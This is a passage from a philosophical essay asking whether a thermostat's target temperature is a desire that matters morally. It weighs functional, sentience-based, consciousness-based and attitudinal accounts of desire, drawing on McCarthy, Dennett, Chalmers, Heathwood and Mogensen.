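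Like Lewis, McCarthy defined belief by considering a whole set of states at once. He proposed criteria for judging a complete assignment of beliefs and goals to a machine. The beliefs should be fairly consistent and should change reasonably in response to what the machine observes, the behaviour should be fairly rational given the goals, and there should be no more beliefs than the behaviour requires, so stones have none. He compared the task to solving a cryptogram. Unless the message is very short, we almost never find two solutions, though we can rarely prove that the one we found is unique. He expected the same to be true of assigning beliefs and goals to any system of practical interest.

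By that comparison, a thermostat is like a very short message. McCarthy himself said that it could instead be assigned one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and that it was not clear which assignment was better. His cryptogram analogy therefore supports ascribing definite beliefs to complicated machines more than to thermostats.

John Searle says he once asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed, and McCarthy gave him the three beliefs. Searle admired McCarthy's "courage", according to the passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), but he rejected the view. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this refutes itself. The same article presents the Chinese room argument, in which a person who knows no Chinese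 follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters well enough to answer questions in Chinese, yet doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

If Searle was right, no amount of complexity in a program's causal role would be enough for genuine belief, and a definition like Lewis's would leave something out. Many philosophers reply that the person in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Either way, Searle's remark about thermostats does little to help a desire theorist. It may be reasonable to start from the fact that thermostats have no beliefs, but that doesn't explain why a thermostat's target doesn't count.

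McCarthy's claim also has less moral content than it may seem to. He thought that a machine's actions could be judged morally only if it had beliefs about the welfare of others, and that no machine of his time had them. He also doubted that people should build machines with a legitimate claim to rights, if that ever became possible, so he evidently did not think his thermostat had such a claim.

Daniel Dennett's position lies between these two. To take the *intentional stance* towards a thing is to predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett held that a genuine believer is anything whose behaviour shows a real pattern that we would miss without this stance. In *Artificial Moral Patients*, Nye and Yoldas describe the pattern as states combining with many kinds of other states to explain many kinds of behaviour. An ordinary thermostat doesn't show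 this pattern.

Dennett did not think this drew a sharp boundary, though. In *True Believers* (1981), he imagined improving a thermostat step by step, giving it several ways to heat the room, eyes to notice people shivering, and an ear so that someone could tell it how cold it was. He thought there was no particular moment at which it would begin to have a real representation of the world. The improvements tie its states more firmly to rooms and people, whereas the original thermostat could control a fish tank just as well.

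Millin (2020), in *Robot Rights, an Approach Appealing to Animal Rights Theory*, uses the intentional stance to extend Peter Singer's preference utilitarianism to robots. One example is Sally, a self-driving car in an Isaac Asimov story, whose keeper refuses to let a visitor transplant her into a newer model because it would harm her. Millin argues that if the stance works on such a machine, we have good reason, though not proof, to think it has preferences, and that preferences of the right kind deserve moral consideration. This is reasonable as a rule about evidence, but the stance's usefulness depends partly on what the observer already knows. A child may find it useful for a thermostat that an engineer can explain without it, yet the thermostat's moral importance can hardly depend on which of them is looking. Dennett would say that the pattern in the thermostat's behavior exists whoever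 is looking. In that case, the moral question is how rich a pattern has to be to count, and why.

### Adding conditions to the role

#### The possibility of error

Several philosophers have tried to say what a state must do, beyond varying with the world and affecting behaviour, to be a belief or desire. Fred Dretske argued that a belief must be able to be wrong. As Nye and Yoldas explain his point, tree rings indicate a tree's age but are not mistaken if they fail to match it. This condition excludes tree rings, pavements and bald heads. The thermostat seems to meet it, because a lamp next to the sensor will make it leave the heating off in a cold room.

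However, we can always describe such a case so that there is no error. Perhaps the sensor's state means that either the room is warm or there is a lamp nearby, which was true. Speaks points out that if a state's content is simply whatever causes it, every false belief becomes a true belief of this either-or kind. Stalnaker avoids this by appealing to what would cause the state under optimal conditions, in which nothing misleads the system. But he cannot define those conditions as the ones in which the system's beliefs are true, since that would make his account circular. Speaks notes that even ruling out illusions raises this problem if an illusion is an experience that misrepresents the world.

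Even if this can be sorted out, the possibility of error can only be used to classify systems. A smoke alarm can be wrong about a fire, but that gives nobody a reason to care about the alarm. A desire can also be frustrated without any mistake, as when a football fan wanted their team to win and knows that it lost.

#### Learning

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske also held that a state is a belief only if, through the individual's own learning, it came to control behaviour because of what it indicates. When a rat learns that a light means food, for example, the state that registers the light comes to guide the rat's movements because it registers the light. This condition excludes thermostats, because an engineer connected the sensor to the switch, and inborn reflexes, however useful they are to the animal.

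J. T. Whyte applied a similar idea to desire, which offers another way out of the circle. He starts from basic goals, which he defines without mentioning the content of any belief. As Nye and Yoldas present it, a state is a basic goal of getting O if getting O ends the state and makes the system more likely, when the state returns, to repeat what led to O. If someone craves cherries, tasting them does both. A hard blow to the stomach may also end the craving, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to seek out another blow. We can then define representations by how they help to achieve basic goals, and define further goals in terms of those representations.

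An ordinary thermostat has no basic goals in this sense. It turns the heating off when the room reaches 72 degrees, but reaching that temperature doesn't change how it behaves next time. A controller that came to favour whichever of two heaters had warmed the room faster would have a basic goal, but most people would find it no easier to care about than the thermostat.

It is also hard to see why learning should matter morally. An exact copy of an adult human, assembled by accident this morning, would have learnt nothing, so on Dretske's theory it would have no beliefs yet. If it were thirsty, its lack of a past would be a very poor reason not to give it water. Whyte's version handles this case better because it depends only on how the system would respond to success, but the two-heater controller passes that test too.

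#### One belief serving many desires

Nye and Yoldas also require that a belief be able to serve many goals, as a rat's map of a pool can. If Mary believes that there is a desk in her room and wants exactly one desk there, she will turn down a friend's offer of another. With a different goal, the same belief would lead her to do something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical robot that stores a sentence that means the chemical formula for water is H2O and draws on it when appropriate. Such a robot could use the sentence to answer an exam question or to work out how to make hydrogen.

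This excludes thermostats and chess programs, because a chess program's states for pieces and winning do nothing outside chess. Nye and Yoldas think that vertebrates, octopuses, crustaceans, bees and spiders pass. Writing in 2021, they thought it extremely unlikely that any existing AI system did, because the systems had such narrow ranges of tasks. That reason is much weaker now that a single language model can work on tasks in many fields. Nye and Yoldas expected exploratory robots and personal assistants to be the most likely AI systems to pass.

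They argue that, on any plausible theory of wellbeing, only things with mental states can benefit or suffer harm in the sense that matters. They also think that nothing could have mental states with definite contents without flexibility. This gives a desire theorist a reason to exclude the thermostat, not just a way to classify it. If there is no fact about whether the thermostat wants 72 or 76, there is no fact about whether it has what it wants, and so there is no satisfied or frustrated desire to count.

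The thermostat keeps the room at 72 on either reading, but this doesn't show that it wants 72. If a thing wanted whatever state it tends to return to, a stone that rolls back to the bottom of a hollow when pushed would want to be at the bottom. So the thermostat's indefinite goal is a good reason to leave it out, but that reason doesn't apply to systems with definite goals. A robot vacuum cleaner uses one map for several tasks, and when its battery runs low there isn't much doubt about where it is trying to go.

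#### Flexible means to one end

William James gave the classic example of flexible means in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings move towards a magnet but just press against a card if one is in the way, while Romeo, moving towards Juliet, finds a way around or over a wall. McCarthy's heating system behaved like the filings. When the valve stuck, McCarthy shut the whole system down until the house had cooled, then let both floors warm up together. The system could physically have done the same, but it could not detect that its first action had failed.

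Flexibility of this kind also helps to identify a system's goal. If a thermostat checked a second sensor whenever a lamp was warming the first, we would have some reason to say that its goal was a warm room and not just a warm sensor. But any navigation program that finds another route when a road is closed also meets the condition. The condition also needs careful wording to include a person who is almost completely paralysed and can act only by moving their eyes. Presumably the relevant ability is working out what to do with whatever means one has, and the paralysed person can do that well. Yet people differ greatly in this ability, and nobody thinks that a resourceful person's thirst matters more than anyone else's. A defender of the condition could say that only a minimum of this ability is required, but would still have to explain why a system's desires should begin to matter once it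 can find a second way to satisfy them.

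## Counting only the desires of sentient beings

It is easier to say what a system wants if it learns, has many beliefs and can pursue its goals in different ways, but these features give us little reason to care whether it gets what it wants. Sentience seems to give a better reason. Pain is bad for whoever feels it. A thermostat feels nothing when the room gets cold, and many people would say this fully explains why its target temperature doesn't count morally.

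But a desire theorist who says that the deceived businessman is badly off, even though he feels fine, can't exclude the thermostat just because it feels nothing. They have to say what a being must feel, or be able to feel, for its desires to count, and why.

### Three rules and five cases

People who want to tie desires to feeling may have any of these rules in mind:

- The *sentience requirement* is about the holder. A desire counts only if whoever has it is capable of experiences that feel good or bad. The desire itself and its satisfaction may both go unfelt.
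- The *conscious-desire requirement* is about the desire. It counts only if its holder consciously experiences it, or at least could.
- The *awareness requirement* is about the outcome. A satisfied desire counts only if its holder is aware that it is satisfied.

Five cases help to separate them. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* describes a writer under a repressive regime who wants above all for people in his field to read his book. A friend smuggles the manuscript abroad, where it is published and does very well, but the writer never finds out. In the second case, a woman who wants her sister to get a certain job is in a dreamless sleep when the firm decides to hire the sister. The third concerns a dead person's wish. In Brian Tomasik's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2006), a dying grandfather asks for his fortune to go to his favourite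 grandson. Only one person hears the request, and if that person keeps quiet, they will get some of the money and can give it to charity. The fourth case is a zombie (an imagined being that functions like a human but has no consciousness) that achieves its goal of publishing a book, and the fifth is a thermostat whose room reaches 72 degrees.

| Case | Sentience requirement | Conscious-desire requirement | Awareness requirement |
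|---|---|---|---|
| The author's unnoticed success | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| The sleeper's wish for her sister | Counts | Counts if it is enough that she could become conscious of it | Does not count until she wakes and hears the news |
| The grandfather's wish | Counts if it is enough that he was sentient when he had it | Counts if it is enough that it was conscious when he had it | Does not count |
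| The zombie's book | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| The thermostat's target | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

All three rules exclude the zombie and the thermostat, which is probably why people seldom distinguish between them. They give different results only for people, so only people can lose out when we choose one rule over another.

The sleeper's wish meets the sentience requirement because of the word "capable". Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, draws the same distinction for consciousness. Whether a being has welfare could depend on its having the capacity for consciousness or on its being conscious at that moment. On the second version, nobody in a dreamless sleep would have any welfare. Lee has some sympathy for that version but calls it quite radical, and he defends the capacity version.

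Whether the grandfather's wish counts depends on when he has to be sentient. He was sentient when he made it but isn't when the lawyers divide the money, and the sentience requirement doesn't specify which time matters. Tomasik found the case hard. He wants other people to carry out his own wishes about the world, and he leaned towards thinking that everyone's wishes deserve the same treatment, but he wasn't sure.

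### Singer's prerequisite claim

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer claimed that a being must be capable of suffering and enjoyment to have any interests. He argued that a schoolboy who kicks a stone does nothing against its interests, because it cannot suffer and so has none, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked. Sagoff's *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics* quotes a passage in which Singer says that only a being with subjective experiences can have interests "in the full sense", although people may speak of a tree's interests too.

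If welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain, it follows almost immediately that only the desires of sentient beings count. A desire theorist needs a further argument. Comparing a stone with a mouse doesn't help, because the stone lacks both desires and feelings, and the mouse presumably has both. To support the sentience requirement, we would need an example of something that has desires but cannot suffer, and a reason to think that its desires don't count.

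Joseph Moore, in *Is Animal Liberation Speciesist?*, complains that the prerequisite claim is the weakest part of Singer's argument and that the revised edition, *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), adds nothing to support it. Hedonism is one of many theories of welfare, and on some of the others plants have interests. Aristotle thought it good for any living thing to perform its natural functions, such as nutrition, growth and reproduction. It seems natural to say that sunlight is good for a plant and that pure alcohol is bad for a bacterium.

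Moore supports this with an argument modelled on Singer's. Singer reasons that human pain matters and that other animals feel the same kind of pain, so theirs matters too. Moore replies that it is good for people to take in nutrients and keep their bodies going, apart from any pleasure it gives them, and that all living things do the same. If Singer gives equal consideration to the interests of every species, he has to explain why he stops at animals. Moore calls stopping there "kingdomism". Singer could look for a reason to give animals priority over trees, but that reason might also give humans priority over animals.

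This is a good objection to Singer, but a desire theorist can avoid most of it by holding, as R. G. Frey did, that interests depend on desires, not needs. That excludes most plants without mentioning sentience. On Moore's alternative, the bacterium would have interests but the thermostat would not. He thinks that rain is bad for a laptop only in the sense that it is bad for the laptop's owner, and that a robot programmed to recharge itself would not have interests as living things do, because its behaviour has such a different explanation from theirs.

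Part of his complaint does carry over, namely that Singer asserts a link between interests and feeling without arguing for it. Someone who bases interests on desires needs that argument even more than Singer does.

### Imagining oneself in the other's place

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who replied to Moore in the comments, argued that we can imaginatively take up the perspective of any genuine welfare subject. We can put ourselves in the place of a pig on a factory farm and judge how bad it would be, but we can't do the same for a laptop or a mushroom, because neither has a perspective.

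R. M. Hare had long held that moral thinking requires an exercise of this kind. As Coetzee (1992) explains in a thesis on Hare, the method begins with two features of moral judgements. They are universalisable, meaning that whoever makes one must judge all relevantly similar cases the same way, and prescriptive, meaning that they tell people what to do. Suppose a landlord judges that he ought to turn off a tenant's heating. He must then accept that his own heating ought to be turned off in a case where he is the tenant, with the tenant's circumstances and preferences. To find out whether he can accept that, he has to imagine being cold and wanting to be warm as much as the tenant does. If he does this for everyone his decision affects, he ends up weighing all their preferences by strength, as though they were his own. This is roughly how Hare got from the logic of moral words to utilitarianism.

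When the landlord tries to imagine being the thermostat, there seems to be nothing to imagine. It isn't like anything to be a thermostat in a cold room, so he has nothing to object to. In *Moral Reasoning about the Environment*, Hare (1987) concluded that we owe duties directly only to sentient beings. He distinguished things that can value something from things that can only have value. A forest, for example, may have great value without valuing anything.

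Moore objected to Chappell that what people can imagine is an accident of their psychology. Whether a creature has welfare can't depend on how imaginative some other creature is. And if Thomas Nagel was right that people cannot know what it is like to be a bat, they may not be able to know what it is like to be a pig either, in which case the test would exclude the animals it was supposed to protect. Chappell could answer that what matters is whether a creature has a perspective, not whether anyone else can adopt it. That seems right, but it makes the imagining unnecessary and returns us to the bare claim that only beings with a perspective count.

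Imagination can also lead us to extend moral concern too far. Tomasik says he doesn't care about corporations apart from the people in them but is more inclined to care about unconscious alien agents. He suspects this is because he finds it easier to imagine being the alien. But someone who vividly imagines being an unconscious alien has very likely imagined a conscious one instead.

A desire theorist must also say which desires the landlord has when he imagines himself in the thermostat's place. If he keeps his own indifference to what happens to a thermostat, the test is unfair, since a teetotaller could dismiss a drinker's wishes in the same way. If he takes on the thermostat's desires instead, he is disposed to keep the room at 72, and he cannot learn from the test whether thwarting that disposition matters. He can say that he would feel nothing, but he would also feel nothing if a guest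 secretly read his diary while he was in the shower (another of Tomasik's examples), and he may still object to that. The natural reply is that the diary's owner has at least felt the wish for privacy, so the landlord has a felt wish to take on. But this reply assumes that the wish has to be one that somebody can feel, which is already the conscious-desire requirement.

### The zombie trolley cases

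In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers gives the example of a zombie, a being with goals but no experiences. A runaway trolley will hit whoever is on one of two tracks, and you choose which track. In every version of the case, you are to ignore any good the zombies might do for others.

If one conscious human is on one track and one zombie is on the other, Chalmers has a strong judgement that you should save the human. He would still save one human over five zombies, though this judgement is weaker. People disagree widely about whether to save a single conscious chicken or a whole planet of humanoid zombies, and Chalmers finds his own intuitions quite unclear. In practice he would kill the chicken, mainly because he might be wrong about zombies. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that each zombie matters as much as a chicken, a thousand zombies have the same expected importance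 as one chicken, and a planet of eight billion zombies has the same expected importance as eight million chickens.

The intuitions Chalmers is confident about in these cases support giving zombies less moral weight than humans, whereas the sentience requirement gives them none. Let $z$ be the importance of a zombie's life as a fraction of a human's. Saving one human over one zombie requires only that $z < 1$, which would be true even if zombies' desires counted in full, because the human also has pleasures to lose. Saving one human over five zombies requires that $5z < 1$, so a zombie could still matter nearly a fifth as much as a person. Only a verdict in favour of the chicken would require $z$ to be practically zero, and Chalmers can't bring himself to give that verdict.

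The zombie cases also vary consciousness rather than sentience. Chalmers thinks that consciousness is probably required for moral standing but that the capacity for good or bad feelings is not. One of his reasons is that it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan, who is conscious and has goals but no such feelings. A defender of the sentience requirement can therefore use his zombie cases but can't cite his conclusion as support.

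He is willing to suppose that zombies have desires. His intuition is that having goals, even with no feeling attached, is enough to give a conscious creature moral standing, but he has no such intuition about a zombie with the same goals. The view that only the desires of sentient beings count needs this sort of judgement, though he describes his views about zombies as unsettled.

### Requiring the desire to be conscious

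Stijn Bruers argues in *Why only conscious preferences matter* that a desire counts only if it is itself a conscious preference, meaning one that a conscious being *can* consciously experience. You were probably not thinking about your wish to stay alive a minute ago, but danger would have brought it to mind, so it was already a conscious preference. The sleeper's wish for her sister counts for the same reason.

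A stricter rule would include only the preferences someone is feeling now. Tomasik calls these active and the rest passive. Active preferences are at least easier to count, since passive ones are endless. Most people, for example, presumably have a passive preference that no elephant pick them up with its trunk and hold them upside down. But for most of every day, people don't feel their wish to stay alive, and the stricter rule would ignore it during that time, so Bruers's lenient version is much more plausible.

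His argument for it goes roughly as follows:

1. Only welfare matters, and a being's welfare measures how strongly it prefers its situation, by its own lights.
2. The strength of a preference is how strongly it tends to attract the being's attention when it is at stake.
3. So a being with no mechanism for controlling attention has preferences of zero strength.
4. Any such mechanism unavoidably produces consciousness.
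5. So the preferences of unconscious beings have zero strength and count for nothing.

The fourth step relies on the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory. On this theory, the brain controls its attention by keeping a simplified model of what its attention is doing, and people experience that model as awareness.

If the argument worked, it would solve the problem elegantly, without a separate filter to justify. The thermostat's desire could stay in the simple sum that weights each desire by its strength, but it would add nothing because its strength would be zero.

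A reader objected that plants make trade-offs without any model of their own attention, for instance by tolerating drier soil where there is enough light. Bruers answered that he was using "strength" to mean how much a signal is amplified. The reader pointed out that plants also adjust the intensity of their internal signals, and Bruers conceded that his idea was incomplete or perhaps wrong. Another reader thought it strange that our preferences should matter because of a cognitive limitation, the need to focus, which an AI system able to work on everything at once might not have. Bruers replied that some animals may have evolved wings because they couldn't outrun their predators, and nobody finds it strange that birds can fly. His reply is fair about where an ability comes from, but it doesn't explain why moral importance should depend on it.

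The definition of strength is doubtful even for people. A mosquito bite can hold someone's attention all evening while their wish for their children to be happy hardly enters their mind, yet it would be odd to say that they care more about the bite. Bruers can reply that the wish would hold their attention if the children were in danger. This reply helps with parents but not with a thermostat, which has only one goal and so can't divide its attention. That goal might have no strength, but it might equally just have no other goals to compete with.

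### Requiring awareness of success

*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* sets the strictest requirement, which is that to benefit, someone must be aware both of the thing they want and that they want it. Awareness here means knowledge that is consciously present to the knower. A zombie or an advanced computer might know that it had what it wanted, but could not be aware of it.

The argument starts from Parfit's case of a stranger whose recovery you want but never learn about. Counting only self-regarding desires would explain why you gain nothing from his recovery, but the oppressed author's desire is certainly about his own life, and he doesn't seem to benefit either. In both cases, the person never finds out that the desire was satisfied. If you do learn that the stranger recovered, you seem better off, although your desire is no more about you than before.

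Other cases also suggest that awareness of satisfied desires affects well-being. Ann and Beth are twins with exactly the same desires. Both want the town to refurbish its park, but only Ann knows that the work is under way. Ann seems better off. Another person has excellent but misleading evidence that all their desires are frustrated, when in fact all are satisfied. They are miserable every day, and it is very hard to call them perfectly well off. And if awareness made no difference, a person should happily accept a dollar to forget that any of their desires are satisfied.

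One can explain all of this without an awareness requirement by supposing that people who want something usually also want to know whether they have it. The author then has one satisfied desire and one frustrated desire. The paper answers with the example of a dog that wants its owner to be home while the owner is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to know that its owner is home, but it seems no better off until it finds the owner.

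That is a good example, but it also raises a problem for the awareness requirement. One must be aware that one has the desire, and the paper adds that one must infer that it is satisfied. An animal with no concept of knowledge presumably has no concept of desire either. If so, the dog doesn't benefit even when its owner walks out of the bathroom and it goes wild with joy. R. G. Frey's argument against animal desires relied on a similar requirement, and the sensible remedy is the same here. It should be enough for the dog to be aware of its owner and to want them there.

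With that repair, the awareness requirement has an advantage over its rivals. It excludes the thermostat for reasons that come entirely from human cases, so the exclusion is not ad hoc. It also keeps part of what attracted people to desire theories, because it still requires actual success and not just the belief that one has succeeded.

If awareness were required only for benefits, a thermostat in a cold room could be badly off but never well off, which is worse than the problem we started with. So a frustrated desire must also harm only someone who is aware of the frustration. The paper seems to accept this in its discussion of Lois Lane, who wants to kiss Superman and not Clark Kent, and who becomes worse off only when she learns that she has kissed both. But then a man whose family secretly despises him loses only the benefit of their love, whereas most desire theorists wanted to say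 that the contempt itself harms him.

### Why should an unrelated capacity matter?

Anyone who wants unnoticed successes to count has to rely on a rule about who holds the desire. Suppose the zombie lives the same life as the oppressed author. It writes the same book under the same regime, a friend smuggles the book out, and the book does well, but the news never arrives. Neither author feels anything when the book succeeds. The human author can enjoy other things, such as his breakfast, but the main objection is that this ability does not seem to explain why it would be good for him that strangers are reading his book.

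In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit describes an answer that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered, which derives the requirement from experientialism, the view that only what affects a subject's conscious experience can matter for its welfare. This would exclude the zombie's success, but it would also exclude the human author's, so it doesn't help someone who wants to count the author's success.

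Without such a derivation, the requirement looks ad hoc. Bradford (2023), in *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity*, argues that it is a mistake to insist that welfare requires consciousness without a compelling rationale. If consciousness isn't important for welfare in any systematic way, the insistence is objectionably "consciousist". The word is evidently modelled on "speciesist", which makes the charge awkward for people who insist on sentience, since they often accuse others of speciesism.

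Mogensen defends the requirement by comparing it with the usual restrictions, but he doesn't rely on the comparison and goes on to look for a better-motivated theory. That was wise, because some of those restrictions have a rationale beyond avoiding awkward examples. Counting only intrinsic desires, for instance, keeps us from counting the means to a good thing as a second good thing. And if the only support for a restriction is the verdicts it implies, it can't be a reason to accept those verdicts.

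A more promising reply is that the objection confuses two questions. Lee distinguishes what makes someone better or worse off from what makes something able to be better or worse off at all. Satisfied desires might be the whole answer to the first question, and sentience or consciousness the answer to the second. Mogensen mentions this option too, although he assumes for the sake of argument that anything capable of having welfare goods is a welfare subject. Similarly, in an election, the mark on the ballot determines which candidate gets the vote, while the electoral roll determines whether the ballot counts. The breakfast objection therefore loses some of its force, because a condition on who can benefit doesn't have to be part of every benefit.

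A rule about whose desires count still needs a justification. Lee holds that consciousness makes something a welfare subject, and he is inclined to treat this as a basic part of a theory of welfare rather than derive it from deeper principles. In support, he points out that it sounds wrong to ask whether a houseplant has a life worth living, or whether you are doing better or worse than McDonald's. People also ordinarily think that someone who dies stops being a welfare subject, which fits his view because the dead have lost the capacity for consciousness.

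The argument from death doesn't favor consciousness over other accounts of what makes something a welfare subject, though. The dead have also lost the ability to want anything or act on it, so a theory that makes functional desires the criterion predicts the same result. The odd questions are better evidence, but a desire theorist can reply that it doesn't sound wrong to ask the more modest question of whether a zombie is getting what it wants.

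Lee also points out that being made of atoms is necessary for nearly everything that is good for anyone, yet nobody thinks that atoms are ethically significant. This counts against the bare sentience requirement, because its defenders must explain what sentience contributes as well as claim that it is necessary.

Chalmers agrees that a person can have unconscious desires, and that satisfying them may be worth more than any experience it leads to. He proposes that consciousness enables satisfied desires, knowledge and friendship to have value for someone. On his account, things are genuinely meaningful only to a conscious being, and they have to *be* something to a being before they can be good for it. He adds, as an optional part of the proposal, that consciousness may enable this value by acquainting the being with at least some part of reality. He calls the whole explanation speculative.

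This is the best available answer to the breakfast objection because it shows that the capacity is more closely related to the author's desire than it seemed. The consciousness that lets the author enjoy his breakfast also lets him hope for his book, picture its readers and dread its failure. The zombie has never experienced any of this. A critic can reply that the zombie cares about its book too, if caring means working for years, taking risks and refusing to give up. The dispute is then about whether something can matter *to* a being that has no experiences, and I doubt that either side can settle it without again relying on intuitions about zombies.

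The proposal also seems to support a slightly different requirement from sentience. If the author's desire for the book counts partly because he can consciously hope for it, then his consciousness should give no reason to count a desire he could never bring to mind. That again favours Bruers's rule, or at least its conclusion, over a rule that requires only that the holder be sentient.

The proposal is also about consciousness, and a being might experience things without being able to feel good or bad. DeGrazia (2020), in *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, tries to close this gap by separating aims a thing merely has from aims it cares about. A self-driving car has the aim of reaching its destination. Suppose it also had conscious perception, memory and self-awareness, but only did what its makers built it to do and didn't mind the prospect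 of its own destruction. DeGrazia holds that it would have no interests, and that we could admire it but not sympathise with it. If it tended to feel frustrated when its aims failed and satisfied when they succeeded, it would be sentient and would have interests. On this account, sentience matters because caring about an aim involves having feelings about it, which makes the feeling part of the desire rather than a separate fact about the being that has it.

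## Making feeling part of the desire itself

If caring about an aim already involves having feelings about it, a desire theorist may only need to say which kind of desire the theory is about, without adding a rule about whose desires count. The thermostat would then be excluded because it doesn't want a warm room in the relevant sense, and the theorist wouldn't have to explain why a desire of the relevant kind doesn't count when a thermostat has it.

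The philosopher L. W. Sumner suggested this in 1996, in passing and without being a desire theorist himself, and Heathwood later argued for it at length. Unlike a functional desire, an attitudinal desire involves being attracted to the thing one wants. In Sumner's words, which Mogensen quotes, it can mean looking forward to something "with gusto or enthusiasm". When President George H. W. Bush gave in to some of the Democrats' demands to reduce the deficit, he explained, "I didn't want to, but felt I had to". This is an ordinary thing to say, but it would make no sense if all desires were functional, because he chose to do it and so must have wanted to.

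Heathwood takes such remarks as evidence that the word "want" has two meanings. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which one of two friends planning a day together says, "I don't want us to do what I want us to do". The speaker means that they should do whatever the other friend would like. If "want" had only one meaning, the speaker would be contradicting themselves.

### Four human cases

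Suppose you leave the last slice of pizza, though it looks delicious, because you don't want to be the person who takes it. As Mogensen tells this case of Heathwood's, you get what you want, yet it is natural to say that you sacrificed your own interest for the sake of etiquette. A theory that counts functional desires can't easily agree, since you did what you most wanted to do, and it has the same trouble with nearly every voluntary sacrifice. If only attitudinal desires count, you did make a sacrifice, because the pizza appealed to you and good manners didn't, so you missed out on the pizza and gained nothing in return.

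In Heathwood's original version, you leave the slice for a friend who is longing for it too. He adds that if you would love to see your friend eat it, or would feel guilty about eating it yourself, then giving it up may well be best for you. So he doesn't exclude desires just because they are unselfish. A fan's desire that the team win also counts, provided the fan is keen on it.

Heathwood uses the distinction on three other cases. In one, a smoker spends a month giving up cigarettes. He craves them almost constantly, but at every moment he wants even more not to smoke, and he succeeds. A theory that counts functional desires seems to imply that he had a very good month. But he would call it dreadful, and if he died of something unrelated at the end of it, he would never get the health benefits. On Heathwood's view, the month was bad because cigarettes attracted him and abstaining did not.

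In another case, from Fred Feldman, a woman looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She thinks she wouldn't want that either, but she isn't at all worried. If the strength of a desire depends on what a person would give up to satisfy it, her desire not to be eaten is one of her strongest of the day, and it is fully satisfied. Overhearing the remark would then have done her a tremendous amount of good, which would be very odd. Heathwood instead measures the strength of an attitudinal desire by how much the desired thing appeals to the person, so her desire hardly counts.

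The last case is Parfit's addict, who never runs out of the drug. Heathwood says that if the addict takes the drug without enthusiasm, getting it is no benefit. If the drug really appeals to the addict and has no bad effects, he accepts that getting it is a benefit, much like a new hobby.

None of these four cases involves a machine, but Heathwood later considers something like one when he asks whether his view excludes too much. He imagines a coolly rational being that sets out to win a game of chess and wins, which might seem to be good for it. He warns against picturing Spock, the reserved half-human in *Star Trek*, who has feelings and even cries. The being must win the way IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does, and it must not mind losing. Heathwood thinks such a being gets nothing out of winning. He allows that winning might be good for it in the way that sunshine is good for a plant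 or an oil change is good for a car, but he denies that this kind of good matters morally.

The chess case doesn't prove much by itself, because saying that the being doesn't mind losing comes close to stipulating the answer. The smoker and pizza cases support the view better, since people have firm opinions about what such experiences are like for them. These cases give a desire theorist a reason to accept the restriction that doesn't depend on the thermostat case, which the bare sentience requirement lacked.

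The restriction also lets successes and failures count when the person doesn't know about them. The deceived businessman longs for his family's love, so their contempt frustrates an attitudinal desire even if he never finds out. The author under the repressive regime was passionate about his book, so its success abroad can be good for him. One drawback is that attitudinal desires are harder to measure than functional ones, which economists have preferred because they show up in people's choices. Heathwood replies that making welfare easy to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare more likely to be true.

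### Whether attraction has to be conscious

The zombie author is a harder case, because something in it may play the same role as enthusiasm in a human. If enthusiasm has to be felt, the zombie has none, and the theory excludes its desire as well as the thermostat's. But then the theory requires consciousness after all, as part of wanting something.

In a passage that Mogensen quotes, the philosopher Eden Lin says that part of having an attitudinal desire is having a certain feeling about what one wants. Lennon, in *The Value of Cognitive Experience*, also understands Heathwood's "genuine attraction" as something conscious. Heathwood says that attitudinal and functional desires plainly differ in what it is like to have them, but he doesn't think that an attitudinal desire is just a functional one with a feeling added. He thinks that a person with an attitudinal desire relates to the thing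 they want in a different way.

If Lin is right, the argument from simple systems relies on an ambiguity in "desire". The premise that satisfying a desire counts is plausible only for attitudinal desires, while the premise that having a desire is just being in a certain functional state is plausible only for functional ones. Mogensen agrees that the usual argument for unconscious welfare subjects seems to go wrong in this way, but he thinks a better argument can replace it.

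He proposes that an attitudinal desire involves positive affect towards the thing desired, or at least a disposition to feel such affect. Affect includes emotions and moods, and on many accounts also bodily states such as itches and pains. An influential model by the psychologist James Russell rates affective states by how aroused the person is and how positive or negative the state is. Joy, contentment and awe are all positive but differ in many other respects, which would explain why people can be attracted to things in such different ways. The proposal also treats aversion, which involves negative affect, as the opposite of desire, and this can explain what makes some lives bad and not merely empty.

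Many philosophers and psychologists now think that affect doesn't have to be felt, though William James thought it did, and even Freud considered unconscious emotions "quite out of the question". On the philosopher Jesse Prinz's theory, for example, an emotion registers changes in the body, such as a faster heartbeat, and thereby tracks things that matter to the creature, such as danger or loss, and it isn't obvious that either function requires consciousness.

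Mogensen prefers not to depend on a controversial theory, so he also gives examples. In one, the driver of an out-of-control car is so absorbed in steering that they notice how terrified they were only after the car stops, when they see how far their fingernails have dug into the wheel. But this is an example of unconscious fear only if people are never conscious of what they aren't attending to, which is disputed. The driver may have felt terrified the whole time but been too busy to think about it.

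Experiments by Kent Berridge, Piotr Winkielman and their colleagues, published between 2003 and 2005, avoid this problem. The researchers showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice, gave them a lemon-lime drink, and recorded how much they poured and drank. Thirsty participants poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones. The driver could presumably have noticed the fear by paying attention to it, but when the researchers asked these participants how they felt, their answers didn't depend on which face they had seen. In earlier studies by other researchers, however, subliminal pictures had changed the emotions people reported. Berridge and Winkielman concluded that an affective reaction can change what people do even when they can't detect it through introspection. Winkielman and Gogolushko published a replication in 2018.

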